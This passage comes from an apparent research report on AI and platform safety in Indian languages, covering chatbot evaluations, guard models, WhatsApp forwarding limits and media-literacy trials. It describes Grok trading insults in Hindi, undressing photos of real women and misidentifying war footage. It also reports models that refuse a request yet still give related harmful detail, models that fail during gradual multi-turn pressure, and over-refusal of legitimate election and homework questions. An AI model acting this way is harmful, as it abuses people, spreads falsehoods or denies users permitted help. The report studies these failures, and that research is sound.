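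Some of Fable 5.1's failures resemble those the safety institutes found in Telugu, where a model gave harmful content along with a warning. Fable 5.1 sometimes refused the explicit request but then supplied related practical details. In one case, it declined to name a drug dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, and many discouraged drug use, so the 5.33% includes some answers that another tester might accept.

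In child safety tests under direct access, the model gave a harmless answer to 99.9% of single requests, but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of conversations in which a simulated user gradually pushed it towards harm. On claude.ai, it behaved appropriately throughout 100% of these conversations. Anthropic reports the conversation results by type of harm, not by language, so a good result on single requests in Hindi is little evidence of how the model would behave in a long Hindi conversation.

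These figures are also one version behind, because Anthropic upgraded the model in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Ability in ten Indian languages

Anthropic publishes much more about how well its models work in Indian languages. It uses MILU, a test from the research group AI4Bharat that covers knowledge, including local culture, in English and ten Indian languages. Anthropic's February card gives results for each language and includes models from Google and OpenAI. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in English and five of the Indian languages.

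| Language | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.7 | 95.0 | 91.7 |
| Hindi | 92.8 | 96.3 | 92.4 |
| Bengali | 90.9 | 93.7 | 90.2 |
| Tamil | 88.8 | 93.0 | 88.7 |
| Odia | 87.9 | 91.8 | 87.8 |
| Malayalam | 87.0 | 91.3 | 86.6 |

All three models did slightly better in Hindi than in English, and their largest drop in any of the ten languages was five points. The number of people who speak a language only roughly predicts the score. Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.5% in Kannada, for example, but 89.2% in Marathi, which has far more speakers. By September, Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0% across all 11 languages, up from 89.6% for Sonnet 4.6.

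These scores suggest that a leading model would probably understand ordinary requests in a widely spoken Indian language. But they don't measure whether its answers are harmful, and a model that writes better Marathi could give the man in Pune a more convincing rumour.

MILU covers nine Indian languages that Anthropic's safety tests do not, including Bengali, Tamil and Odia. Mustafa and Wu found a similar imbalance in public benchmarks. Assamese is missing even from the ability tests in the February card.

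A wider test in that card, covering 42 languages, gives a real example of an average hiding a weak result in one language. Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.7% overall and 92.9% in English, but only 76.7% in Igbo. Because Anthropic published the Igbo score, readers can see that it is about 16 points below the English one. The model scored 89.1% in Nepali, one of India's scheduled languages.

These test scores also reflect favourable conditions. Anthropic ran Sonnet 4.6 at its highest setting for "thinking", in which a model works through a problem before answering. With thinking off, it scored about seven points lower on the 42-language test. A company that limits thinking to save money might therefore offer its Indian users a less capable product than the published scores suggest.

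### American politics, American stereotypes and expressed values

Some safety tests depend on knowing which groups or parties are in conflict. To check whether Claude treats political views fairly, Anthropic (2026) uses 1,350 pairs of requests that ask for the same thing from opposite sides. In one pair, one request takes the Democrats' side on healthcare policy and the other takes the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% for even-handedness under direct access, compared with 86.2% for Sonnet 5.

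That is a large improvement, but a model could treat Democrats and Republicans alike without doing the same for the BJP and Congress. Paired requests to defend and oppose the Citizenship (Amendment) Act, for instance, would test Indian politics more directly. An Indian version would also need to compare answers across languages, because a model might discuss a minister freely in English but refuse to in Tamil.

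Anthropic also tests whether models help people spread false voting information. Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful election requests and refused one of 300 legitimate ones. Anthropic's summary doesn't break down the results by country. YouTube rejected false election adverts in the United States but approved similar ones in India, so a good overall result doesn't establish how well a system handles Indian election rules.

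Anthropic tests for stereotypes with BBQ, an English test that *ImplicitBBQ* later extended to caste. Mythos Preview reached 100% accuracy on the BBQ questions whose correct answer is that nobody can know. But BBQ has no caste category, so this score doesn't rule out the kind of caste bias that *ImplicitBBQ* found in Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 is a smaller and older model, and Mythos Preview might do better on the extended test.

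Refusal rates also don't measure what a model emphasises when it answers. In a 2026 study of more than 300,000 conversations, Anthropic found that the values Claude expresses vary by language. This variation is not necessarily a coverage gap. Claude might stress family duty more often in Hindi because its Hindi users ask about family more often, or because training on Hindi text led it to answer the same request differently. Even in the second case, the change of emphasis could be a good adaptation to local custom or an unwelcome assumption about what Hindi speakers want.

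### Grok's abusive replies in Hindi

Developers run their tests before release or under controlled conditions. The best-known incident with a deployed chatbot in Indian languages occurred in March 2025 and involved Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X.

A user asked Grok to list their "10 best mutuals", meaning the accounts they were most closely connected to. When Grok didn't answer, the user repeated the question with a Hindi insult. Grok replied in romanised Hindi with an insult of its own and then gave the list. Other users began provoking it to get similar replies. India's IT ministry said it was in contact with X to find out why Grok had used such language.

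The most likely cause of this behaviour is a product decision, because xAI had promoted Grok as witty, rebellious and willing to answer what other chatbots would not. Grok was also crude in English. Weak Hindi can't explain it, since Grok understood an informal, romanised message and copied its tone fluently, which older classifiers would have struggled to do. Grok also didn't need much local knowledge, because the user had supplied the insult.

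Language may still have played a smaller part. If xAI had trained Grok to avoid certain English slurs but not Hindi ones, Grok's Hindi replies could have been more offensive than xAI intended. To check, someone would have to send Grok equally rude messages in both languages and have speakers of each compare the replies. The viral examples don't allow this comparison because users shared the replies they found funniest or most shocking.

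Whether the replies were harmful is also partly a matter of judgement. A user who swears at a chatbot and gets an insult back has suffered little, and many Indian users enjoyed these exchanges. An insult aimed at a third person or a religious community would be more serious, and a chatbot that copies its users' tone could produce one of those too.

### Checking claims during the May 2025 conflict

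In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days, and false videos spread widely on social media. Many people on X asked Grok whether a video or claim was real. The news agency AFP reported in June that Grok had identified old footage from Khartoum airport in Sudan as a missile strike on Nur Khan, a Pakistani air base. Grok had also said that a video of a burning building in Nepal "likely" showed Pakistan's response to Indian strikes.

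Grok made these mistakes because it lacked the relevant facts. Knowing Hindi or Urdu better would not have helped it identify the airport in a video. A human fact-checker might spend several hours searching for earlier copies of the footage and comparing buildings or runways. Grok answered within moments, when the posts about a new video may all have repeated the same false caption.

This lack of knowledge was more harmful because X let users summon Grok publicly under any post, so one wrong answer could reach everyone reading the thread. Replying "I can't tell where this is" would have been less satisfying but safer. The same weakness would affect answers about a war anywhere, so the errors are poor evidence of a gap between India and other countries.

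AFP has some stake in this subject because it employs fact-checkers and Meta pays it for fact-checking. That is a reason for caution about how typical the Khartoum example was. It casts little doubt on the example itself, which anyone can compare with the original footage. AFP's report doesn't measure how often Grok was right, and Grok may have correctly answered users who asked about obviously recycled videos without any journalist writing about it.

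The child-kidnapping rumours of 2017 and 2018 spread partly because villagers had no quick way to check them. A chatbot might have helped some villagers by correctly identifying the Karachi safety film. It could also have made matters worse by confirming the rumours, because people may give more weight to an apparently neutral answer than to a neighbour's message.

### AI-made images of Muslims and women

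Image generators have made it easier to produce communal propaganda. *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* (2025), by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a research group in Washington, covers 1,326 AI-made images and videos targeting Muslims. They came from 297 public accounts on X, Facebook and Instagram between May 2023 and May 2025. Some of them sexualised Muslim women, and others promoted conspiracy theories about Muslims or made violence against Muslims look attractive.

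Missing local knowledge could explain how some of these pictures got past a generator's safeguards. A request for a picture of a bearded man in a skullcap spitting on food at a market stall contains no slur and mentions no religion. A filter built without knowledge of the rumour about Muslims contaminating food may classify the request as merely unpleasant, while an Indian reviewer would recognise the rumour immediately.

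However, the finished pictures rarely show what prompt or software produced them. Their makers may have used an open model with no filter, in which case better knowledge of Indian rumours at OpenAI or Google would have made no difference. Some may have edited a harmless generated picture or added a hateful caption later. The collection is good evidence that people use image generators for communal propaganda in India, but it can't show which company's safeguards failed.

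Platforms then had a second chance to stop the pictures. Ekō's test adverts, which also used AI-made images, suggest that they often missed it.

By January 2026, users on X were posting photographs of women and asking Grok to remove or reduce their clothing, and Grok often did so publicly. On 2 January, India's IT ministry wrote to X and gave it 72 hours to report what it had done to stop this. Later that month, X restricted Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

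The requests were simple, the system could easily have recognised what users wanted, and women in many countries were affected, so difficulty with Hindi or Indian culture does not explain the problem. X let users edit photographs of strangers and published the results as replies. The restriction suggests that X could have prevented much of the harm by designing the feature differently.

### Political questions

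Gemini, Google's chatbot, caused a political dispute in India in February 2024. When a user asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, it answered that critics had accused him of policies that some experts called fascist. It gave more guarded answers to the same question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior IT minister, said the answer about Modi violated Indian law. Google replied that it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini was not always reliable on political topics.

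The user had asked in English, so weak training in an Indian language wasn't the cause. Gemini might have been trained on more criticism of Modi than of the others, or Google might have written stricter rules about American politics. A handful of answers isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, especially since a chatbot may answer the same question differently when asked again.

In March 2024, before the general election, Google restricted the election questions that Gemini would answer in India. The minister's complaint may not have been the reason, since Google had announced in December 2023 that it would restrict election questions, and it applied similar limits in other countries. The restriction may have prevented some false answers about voting, but it also refused voters who had legitimate questions about candidates. This is the over-refusal that prediction 5 concerns, and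 political pressure can encourage this kind of caution.

### What incident reports leave out

Nobody outside the companies counts a chatbot's ordinary answers, so the failure rate can't be calculated from reported incidents. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million people in India ten answers each a week, or a billion in total. Newspapers might report two of that week's abusive answers whether there were 1,000 (one in a million) or 100,000 (one in 10,000).

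The kind of product also affects which failures become public. Grok posts many of its replies on X, where anyone can read and share them, while most conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are private. Grok may fail more often than its competitors, but its prominence among the Indian incidents doesn't prove this. Proving it would require a test that sends the same requests to each chatbot.

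Language also affects which failures get publicity. None of these incidents clearly resulted from poor training in an Indian language. Such failures could be rare or do little harm, but they could also go unreported. Journalists in Delhi can read an abusive reply in Hindi, and editors abroad can follow a dispute in English. But if a chatbot gave a false and inflammatory answer in Assamese during a private conversation with a student in Assam, the student might be the only person who ever saw it.

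## Which remedies worked on the platforms

Platforms, officials and researchers have tried several ways to reduce harmful content in India or the damage it does. The best evidence comes from randomised experiments on lessons that teach people to recognise false messages. The evidence on WhatsApp's forwarding limits consists of company figures and a simulation. For most other remedies, the only evidence is statements from the companies or from people who worked for them.

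### WhatsApp's limits on forwarding

In July 2018, during the wave of killings over kidnapping rumours, the Indian government threatened WhatsApp with legal action. The next day, the company announced that users in India could forward a message to only five chats at a time (Sturdee, *WhatsApp curbs India service after lynchings*, 2018). It also removed the quick-forward button next to pictures and videos. The government had also wanted a way to trace inflammatory messages, but WhatsApp said that messages would stay encrypted.

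Outside India, users could forward a message to up to 20 chats until January 2019, when WhatsApp extended India's limit of five to all countries. In April 2020 it lowered the limit to one chat for "highly forwarded" messages, those that had already passed through a chain of several forwards. Since 2022, users have been able to send any message with a "forwarded" label to only one group at a time.

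According to company figures that the security firm Sophos takes from the Guardian, the 2018 changes reduced forwarding by 25% worldwide and by more than that in India. The Jakarta Post (2020) reported in late April 2020 that the spread of highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70% after the second limit. WhatsApp was still giving a figure of "over 70%" five years later, when it spoke to Vaid (2025) for *How do Indians navigate WhatsApp misinformation?*

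These large reductions are in forwards, not in the messages people received. Gadgets 360 noted that users could still copy a message's text and paste it into any number of chats. In Brazil, fact-checkers told Poynter (2018) that people were saving videos to their phones and sending them as new messages, which removed the "forwarded" label. If more people used these workarounds after the limits, part of the measured fall came from copies that were no longer counted as forwards, rather than from fewer copies. The 70% figure also covers jokes and festival greetings, so the fall in dangerous rumours could have been larger or smaller than 70%.

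A limit on forwarding might slow a rumour without stopping it. Suppose, as before, that one person sends a rumour to five groups of 100 people and one recipient in 50 does the same. The first three steps then reach 500, 5,000 and 50,000 people. If each person can forward it to only one group, the first step reaches 100 people and each later step reaches twice as many as the one before. The rumour still grows, but it reaches about 50,000 people at the tenth step instead of the third. Under this limit, it dies out only if fewer than one recipient in 100 forwards it, and that share depends on how alarming the rumour is.

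Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, using a simulation based on real groups. They joined public political groups in India, Brazil and Indonesia and recorded their members. The Indian data covered 5,839 groups and about 363,000 users around the 2019 general election. In the simulation, a message started with one random user and spread through people who belonged to more than one group. Each forward was limited to 5, 20 or 256 chats. Lower limits slowed the message by a factor of about ten, and in some cases up to a hundred, but a message that many people wanted to share still reached everyone in the connected network.

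A delay can be useful because most messages are short-lived. About 80% of the images Melo and colleagues tracked disappeared from the groups within two days, so people might stop sharing a slowed image before it spread far. However, the delay may be too short in India. When the researchers used the actual gaps between posts there, 60% of users saw the message within 200 minutes even with the five-chat limit. Some of that speed came from automated, spam-like posting in the Indian groups. Police and fact-checkers also have to use the extra time. BOOM corrected the Karachi kidnapping video a year before it caused panic in Tamil Nadu, so a few more hours would have made little difference.

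Melo and colleagues chose the probability that a user would forward the message, so their simulation can compare limits but can't predict how far a particular rumour would travel. The simulation also covers only public groups and predates the one-chat limit. One of the researchers, Fabrício Benevenuto, told Poynter (2019) that nobody knew how effective the limit of five had been in practice. WhatsApp had told Fortune (2019) that it "carefully evaluated" the limit for six months before extending it, but outsiders can't check that evaluation from a single percentage.

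*Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) examined messages sent while all the limits were in force. About 3,500 people in Uttar Pradesh agreed to share messages from 5,953 groups, sent between October 2023 and June 2024. Messages that had been through at least five forwards still appeared 74,037 times, in about 40% of the groups. A professional fact-checker labelled 2,019 of these messages and found 401 cases of misinformation, 111 of hate speech and 116 of propaganda. Most of the rest were harmless, such as adverts, news and "good morning" greetings.

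The harmful items spread through longer chains of groups, and each group passed them to more others. They might have spread even further without the limits, but Liu and colleagues had no comparable data from before 2018 to test this. Participants also chose which groups to share, so the most hateful groups may be missing from the data.

Neither the company's figures nor these two studies measure violence. The effect of the limits on violence would be hard to isolate because WhatsApp introduced the first one across India at about the same time as police campaigns, arrests and heavy news coverage, any of which could have reduced lynchings. Many villagers had old versions of the app, so if WhatsApp released figures on how quickly each district installed the update, researchers could check whether attacks fell sooner in districts that installed it early. The limits didn't prevent every attack,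 since the Palghar killings happened after them, in April 2020.

### Classifiers in four Indian languages

By October 2021 Facebook had hate-speech classifiers in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Urdu. A spokesperson quoted in Malay Mail (2021) said the company had invested in technology for languages including Hindi and Bengali and "as a result" had halved the amount of hate speech people saw, to 0.05% of content views worldwide.

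The worldwide fall was probably real. Kantor (2020), in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*, put prevalence at about 0.10% for the third quarter of 2020, and Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, reported 0.05% for the second quarter of 2021. But these figures can't show what happened in India. Suppose Hindi and Bengali posts made up 5% of all views, and 0.3% of those views were of hate speech. If new classifiers had eliminated all of that hate speech, worldwide prevalence would have fallen only from 0.10% to 0.085%. Worldwide prevalence could also have halved with no change in Hindi and Bengali, if it had fallen by about 60% in the other languages.

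The fall also had more than one cause. In his *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021*, Rosen credits both better technology and changes to what Facebook showed in its News Feed. Meta says its Hindi and Bengali hate-speech classifiers dated from 2020 or earlier, so they may have been running before the fall began. The incitement classifiers in those languages started in early 2021, but Facebook's first published figures on violence and incitement cover the third quarter of that year, so the public has no earlier figure to compare them with.

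Facebook could have measured prevalence in India, and its researchers had estimated it in Hindi and Urdu for the July 2020 presentation. Kantor explains that the company takes a sample of the content people see and sends it to reviewers who know the language and region. But an ordinary worldwide sample might be too small. With the same assumptions as before, 100,000 views would include about 5,000 in Hindi and Bengali, of which only about 15 would be views of hate speech. If a later sample had 10, the drop could be a real improvement or just chance. Facebook would need a larger sample for each Indian language.

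Rosen's defence of the classifiers is fair, because a Hindi classifier that limits the spread of doubtful posts could reduce how many people see hate speech while deleting very little. A count of removals would miss this benefit. But neither Rosen's post nor the spokesperson's statement gives the prevalence of hate speech in any Indian language. Facebook also told Madhyamam that it had reviewers for 20 Indian languages (*Actively working to prohibit hate speech in India, claims FB*), but that figure also measures effort rather than results.

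### Emergency measures in Assam and Sri Lanka

A platform can also impose temporary limits when violence seems likely. Facebook had no Assamese hate-speech classifier when Assam held its 2021 election. Meta told The Wire that it stopped inflammatory videos from playing automatically in people's video feeds before the vote. It also said that it showed posts to fewer people while staff checked them for hate speech or incitement, and limited the reach of accounts that repeatedly broke its rules.

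These measures are quicker to introduce than a new classifier, but most still depend on finding the harmful posts. Without a classifier, staff would have had to rely on reports, keywords and their own searches, so a new inflammatory video could have spread for some time before anyone limited it. Turning off autoplay for every video in Assam would not have required finding the harmful ones, but it would have inconvenienced users watching films or cricket.

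Internal documents had recommended going further, with a strong temporary limit on posts that accused a group of causing harm. Meta's statement doesn't make clear whether the company adopted this proposal, and it gives no figures on what the measures achieved. A calm election wouldn't have proved that the measures worked, because it might have been calm without them. Facebook could have tested the autoplay measure by applying it to a random half of users and comparing how many inflammatory videos each half watched.

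An account from Sri Lanka suggests that companies sometimes had tools they were not using. After the Easter Sunday bombings of 2019, critics said that one American company had no classifiers for Tamil or Sinhala, the country's two main languages. A policy lead told Bhatia and Elswah that the company eventually deployed a tool called "Green Lantern". The policy lead believed it was a hate-speech classifier and said it had curbed hate speech in both languages. The company kept the tool secret, and the policy lead was unsure whether the company had lacked the resources earlier or had been unwilling to use them.

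If this is right, money and data were not the only obstacles, and Tamil speakers in India might have benefited from the same tool. But it is one person's recollection of a secret system. The company might have built the classifier in a hurry after the bombings, or had an unfinished version that flagged too many harmless posts for everyday use but was worth using when the alternative was more violence. We also can't tell how much the classifier helped, because the Sri Lankan government restricted access to social media during the same emergency, which would have reduced hate speech by itself.

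### Moderators who speak the language

The Tamil study includes interviews with people who ran moderation differently from the large American platforms. One online forum translated its rules when it launched versions in Indian languages, and its Tamil moderators discussed unclear cases with the staff who wrote the rules. When many users broke the same rule, a moderator published a post explaining the rule without naming anyone and sent those users private messages. The moderators relied heavily on users to report abuse.

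This arrangement fixes several problems that Tamil speakers described on larger platforms. Moderators can read the posts they judge and get the guidance changed when they notice a new insult, and users can find out what the rules mean. Reports also become more useful when users understand the rules and expect someone to answer.

However, the evidence that this method works is testimony from the people who do the work, and they may see their own forums favourably. Bhatia and Elswah didn't compare the amount of abuse that stayed up on these forums with the amount on Facebook. The method may also fail in like-minded groups, whose members have little reason to report one another.

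Indian social media companies combined local and national rules. At one company, where Tamil had more users than Hindi, a Tamil employee adapted the guidance and moderators chose which words to block in each language. The policy lead admitted that the company could not enforce the rules equally across languages. Other staff said that hiring reviewers and building software for every language was expensive, so companies prioritized content that could get them into legal trouble.

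Using native speakers as moderators also doesn't remove political pressure. The head of policy at an Indian company said the company had based its rules largely on Indian law and would give police the details of a user whose post had started a riot. A Tamil moderator may understand a joke about a minister and still have to delete it. One forum moderator partly addressed this by telling users when a removal followed a government request, so that they at least knew who had made the decision.

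### Lessons in recognising false messages

Researchers have tested education more rigorously than any of these changes to the platforms. *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2020) tested a single lesson in Bihar, a poor state in northern India, during the 2019 general election. Of the 1,224 participants, 406 were in a control group. The others received a home visit of about an hour, in which a trainer demonstrated two ways to check a message and left a flyer correcting four false political stories. Two weeks later, interviewers tested how well both groups could identify 12 false stories.

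On average, the lesson made no significant difference. Participants already identified 9.9 of the 12 stories correctly, which left limited room for improvement. The visits also took place when party workers were knocking on the same doors, and people may have forgotten some of the lesson in two weeks.

The average combined opposite effects on supporters of different parties. For false stories that favoured the ruling BJP, the lesson helped people who didn't support the party identify about 0.28 more stories, but BJP supporters identified about 0.14 fewer. Without the lesson, BJP supporters were better than other participants at spotting false stories, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the drop. Badrinathan attributes it to people resisting corrections that reflect badly on their own party. Badrinathan says other experiments need to confirm the result, but it is consistent with the finding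 by Banaji and colleagues that people often share hateful messages out of prejudice rather than naivety.

A later trial in Bihar, reported in *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025), had much better results. Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues worked with a state government agency to offer after-school classes to 13,592 students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages. They randomly assigned about half the villages to a course on health misinformation and the rest to a course in spoken English. Each course had four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks. The English course was a placebo, so both groups spent the same time in class.

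Students then rated the accuracy of eight news stories. Half were true, and only two of the eight had come up in class. Those who had taken the misinformation course were better at telling true from false by 0.32 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student on that course did better than about 63% of the students who learned English. Among the false stories, the course helped most with the claim that cow urine cures Covid-19. It also made students slightly more sceptical of true stories, but the gain on false ones was larger.

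About four months later, the researchers phoned a random sample of 2,059 of the students. The benefit had fallen only slightly, to 0.26 standard deviations. The students were also 0.31 standard deviations better at judging political stories, although the course had covered only health. Their parents had improved too, presumably because the students talked about the lessons at home.

Sample size probably doesn't explain why the first trial failed and the second succeeded. By a rough calculation, Badrinathan's experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.17 standard deviations, so it would very likely have detected one of 0.32. The school course lasted six hours instead of one, taught teenagers instead of adults and avoided party politics. Any of these differences could have mattered, and comparing the two trials can't show which did. Amar and colleagues also cite earlier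 experiments in which short tips helped English-speaking internet users in Indian cities but had no effect when researchers delivered them face to face in poorer areas.

The school trial has some weaknesses. Different organisations recruited the teachers for the two courses, so better teaching may explain part of the gain. The students had also volunteered for extra classes and might have been keener than their classmates.

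The more important limitation is that students rated stories in a survey and said what they would share, but Amar and colleagues didn't observe what they forwarded on WhatsApp. Only about one in ten students owned a mobile phone. The course had no overall effect on two measures of behaviour, including whether students volunteered to be a "truth ambassador", although boys became more willing to act. The trial is therefore strong evidence that a longer course can improve judgement, but it doesn't show that the course would stop anyone from joining a mob.

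### Fact-checks and tip lines

A tip line lets people send a suspicious message to fact-checkers and get an answer. WhatsApp told Vaid that it had launched one in India with the Misinformation Combat Alliance, mainly for AI-generated content, and that many fact-checking organisations published through its broadcast channels. The company gave no figures on how many people changed their minds or stopped forwarding a message.

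A tip line also helps only people who already have doubts. The villagers who trusted a warning from a relative had no reason to ask anyone else, and many people who received warnings by word of mouth had no message to send to a tip line. Some users who do check face disapproval when they share what they found. A 19-year-old in Mumbai told Vaid that his family had removed him from their group chat for pointing out false information.

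Corrections can work in the right conditions. Amar and colleagues cite an earlier Indian experiment, again among urban, English-speaking internet users, in which corrections from other users reduced belief in false stories. In Badrinathan's trial, fewer than 5% of trained participants believed either of two false stories immediately after a trainer had corrected them. This is limited evidence that the corrections worked, because belief was also below 10% for half of the stories in the later test.

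*Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (2020) proposes a way to reach people who don't ask for a fact-check. The app would store digital fingerprints of images that fact-checkers had already debunked and compare them with images on the user's phone before encryption. WhatsApp could then warn the user without reading messages on its servers. This might have caught old pictures such as those of the Syrian children, but not a new rumour or a spoken warning. The design's effect on Indian users remains to be tested.

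### Meta's return to user reports

In January 2025, Meta withdrew some of the protections it had spent years building. It would still use software to look for illegal and "high-severity" material, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, but would generally wait for a user to report less severe violations. It also ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, told Fortune (2025) that the changes to the rules on harmful content worried him more than the end of fact-checking.

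According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025), Meta's new hate-speech rules applied worldwide at once, while other major changes began in the United States and would spread later. India therefore got the looser rules immediately. The effect of the change in enforcement in India is less clear, partly because Indian law prohibits some incitement between religious communities, and Meta might still search for posts it considers illegal.

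In its first results, *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta said it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States, while the prevalence of rule-breaking content was "largely unchanged" in most areas. But EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals also fell, by as much as 50%. A company that removed 100 posts, 10 of them wrongly, could halve its mistakes just by removing 50 posts with the same error rate.

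The digital rights group SMEX points out that the prevalence figures are also hard to compare with earlier ones, because Meta had changed what counted as a violation. Suppose 100 views per 100,000 were of hate speech under the old rules, and the new rules permit 30 of them. Prevalence should then fall to 70. If Meta still reports 100, views of content that breaks the new rules have risen by more than 40%, and users also see the content that the new rules now permit.

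Waiting for reports is likely to work worst where they already fail, as they often did in Tamil and Bengali. Internal notes described by Newslaundry (2021) put Facebook's action rate on user reports at "at best 25 percent", and staff had treated that low rate as a reason to review fewer reports. (Meta denied making any budget cuts to hate-speech removal.)

Some of the other remedies were still in place in India in April 2025, when WhatsApp was limiting forwards and working with Indian fact-checkers. But Meta's published figures for India make it hard to see what the January changes did. Its *India Monthly Report* (2023), which Indian rules require, covered the content Meta acted on, proactive rates and users' complaints, but not prevalence. If the reports still follow that format, Indian readers couldn't tell from a lower proactive rate whether they were seeing more hate speech, because the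 rate would be expected to fall when Meta waits for users to complain.

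## Which remedies work for language models

Developers can protect speakers of Indian languages by adding a guard model, which checks requests and answers for harm, or by giving the main model safety training in more languages. Better tests and lists of local slurs can help developers find what a model gets wrong, and governments can require some of this work. Researchers have measured guard models and safety training in some detail, but almost always on benchmarks rather than in products.

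### How IndicGuard's data were made

In June 2026, the Pune research group L3Cube-Labs released *IndicGuard*, which is both a dataset and a guard model. It covers English and ten Indian languages: Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati, Marathi, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam and Urdu. Its source material comes from an earlier Nvidia project, which Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) describe in *CultureGuard*.

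The Nvidia team began with an English collection of safe and unsafe messages. A language model separated messages tied to a particular culture from those that would mean the same anywhere, such as a question about how to rob a house. A second model rewrote the cultural messages for each target region. For India, a request for another joke about Jews might become a request for a joke about Sardars, a term for Sikh men. Four models then voted on whether each rewritten message was safe, and the team kept only those whose result matched the original label. The team then used Google Translate to translate the messages into eight languages, of which only Hindi is Indian. As a check, the team translated them back into English and dropped any whose safety label had changed.

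The vote removes many bad rewrites, but it can also remove useful ones. The team would have thrown out any message that was harmless in the United States but became offensive when the model adapted it to India. Those are the messages an American collection is most likely to lack.

L3Cube translated the Hindi cultural messages, the English general messages and the jailbreaks with Google Translate, producing about 25,000 training examples per language. The group used them to adapt Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Given a conversation and a list of 23 kinds of harm, the resulting guard model labels the request and the answer as safe or unsafe and names any harm it finds. Training needed only two modest graphics cards, so a university or small company could afford to repeat it.

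The cultural examples in Tamil are therefore translations of Hindi versions of American messages. They may teach the model to recognise a Tamil-language joke about Sikhs, but they are unlikely to contain many Tamil caste insults.

### How well the guard models score

Both projects use a score called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision (*P*) is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and recall (*R*) is the share of harmful messages that the model flags. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If a guard model flags 100 messages, 80 of them harmful, and misses another 20 harmful ones, *P*, *R* and F1 are all 0.8. IndicGuard's scores are the average of the F1 for harmful messages and the F1 for harmless ones.

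Joshi and colleagues compared CultureGuard with general guard models on several multilingual tests. On a scale from 0 to 100, Meta's Llama Guard 3 averaged 63.9, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 78.7 and CultureGuard 84.2. PolyGuard, trained on about three times as much data as CultureGuard, averaged 83.1.

Most of CultureGuard's advantage came from plain translation. An English-only Nvidia guard model built on the same base scored 64.2, and training on translated messages raised this to 81.7. Adapting the messages to local cultures added only 1.1 points. The choice of languages mattered more. A version trained only in English and Hindi scored 79.1 on requests in 17 languages, and adding Arabic and Japanese raised that to 84.3. Going from four languages to twelve added one more point.

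On L3Cube's own test, IndicGuard scored 0.881 for requests across all 11 languages, against 0.819 for CultureGuard. Its lead was 5.6 points in Hindi and 8.5 in Malayalam, which CultureGuard had not trained on. But it also led by 3.1 points in English, where extra training in Indian languages should matter little. So part of the advantage may come from the newer base model or from a closer match between IndicGuard's training and test data. L3Cube didn't run Llama Guard or the other general guard models on this test.

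The group also tested IndicGuard on six languages absent from its training data. Its score for requests was below its average for the ten Indian languages it was trained on, by 4 points in Nepali, 5 in Assamese, 7 in Maithili, 9 in Sanskrit, 11 in Dogri and 13 in Konkani. The paper describes the loss as roughly 4% to 8%, which is fair for Nepali, Assamese and Maithili but too low for Sanskrit, Dogri and Konkani. Even in Konkani, though, IndicGuard scored 0.75.

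IndicGuard's result for over-refusal is much less convincing. The paper reports that the model blocked 0% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a standard set of 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. But the same table gives an overall refusal rate of 58.44%, or 263 of the 450 requests. The model must therefore have refused at least 63 of the 250 harmless requests, or about a quarter. The published percentages are consistent only if the evaluation counted a single request as harmless.

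One example in the dataset suggests how such mistakes arise. A student asks in Marathi for help with an essay in favour of the British Raj, and a human annotator labelled the request unsafe for identity hate. The text stored as the chatbot's answer is actually the student's explanation that the essay is for an English class. A guard model trained on many examples like this would block legitimate homework requests.

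Facebook's classifiers are a precedent for guard models, but the company never published their effect on hate speech in any Indian language. The evidence for IndicGuard and CultureGuard is better because outsiders can download both and test them. But that evidence comes only from benchmarks, and a guard model in a real product would also have to handle romanised spelling, long conversations and users who rephrase a blocked request.

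### Safety training in more languages

A guard model leaves the main model unchanged, so it doesn't help companies that build apps without it. Safety training changes the main model's own answers.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes a way to produce training examples in many languages by turning harmful English requests into templates. For example, the request might be to write a message saying that Muslim shopkeepers are poisoning food. A model replaces the harmful parts with labelled gaps, leaving "write a message saying that [group] are [harmful act]". This harmless template is then translated, and a model fills the gaps in the new language. It can use generic harmful phrases, the names of local groups, or harmless phrases that turn the request into one about rats spoiling grain. The harmless versions teach the model being trained not to refuse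 every request with similar wording.

The researchers used these examples to train four small open models. They first showed each model suitable refusals and helpful answers, then trained it to prefer the better of its own answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer and the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused, averaged across up to 60 languages. The last two columns give scores on a school mathematics test.

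| Model | Harmful answers, before | Harmful answers, after | Over-refusal, before | Over-refusal, after | Maths, before | Maths, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 6.3 | 63.3 | 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 | 1.3 | 23.2 | 6.0 | 80.2 | 72.4 |
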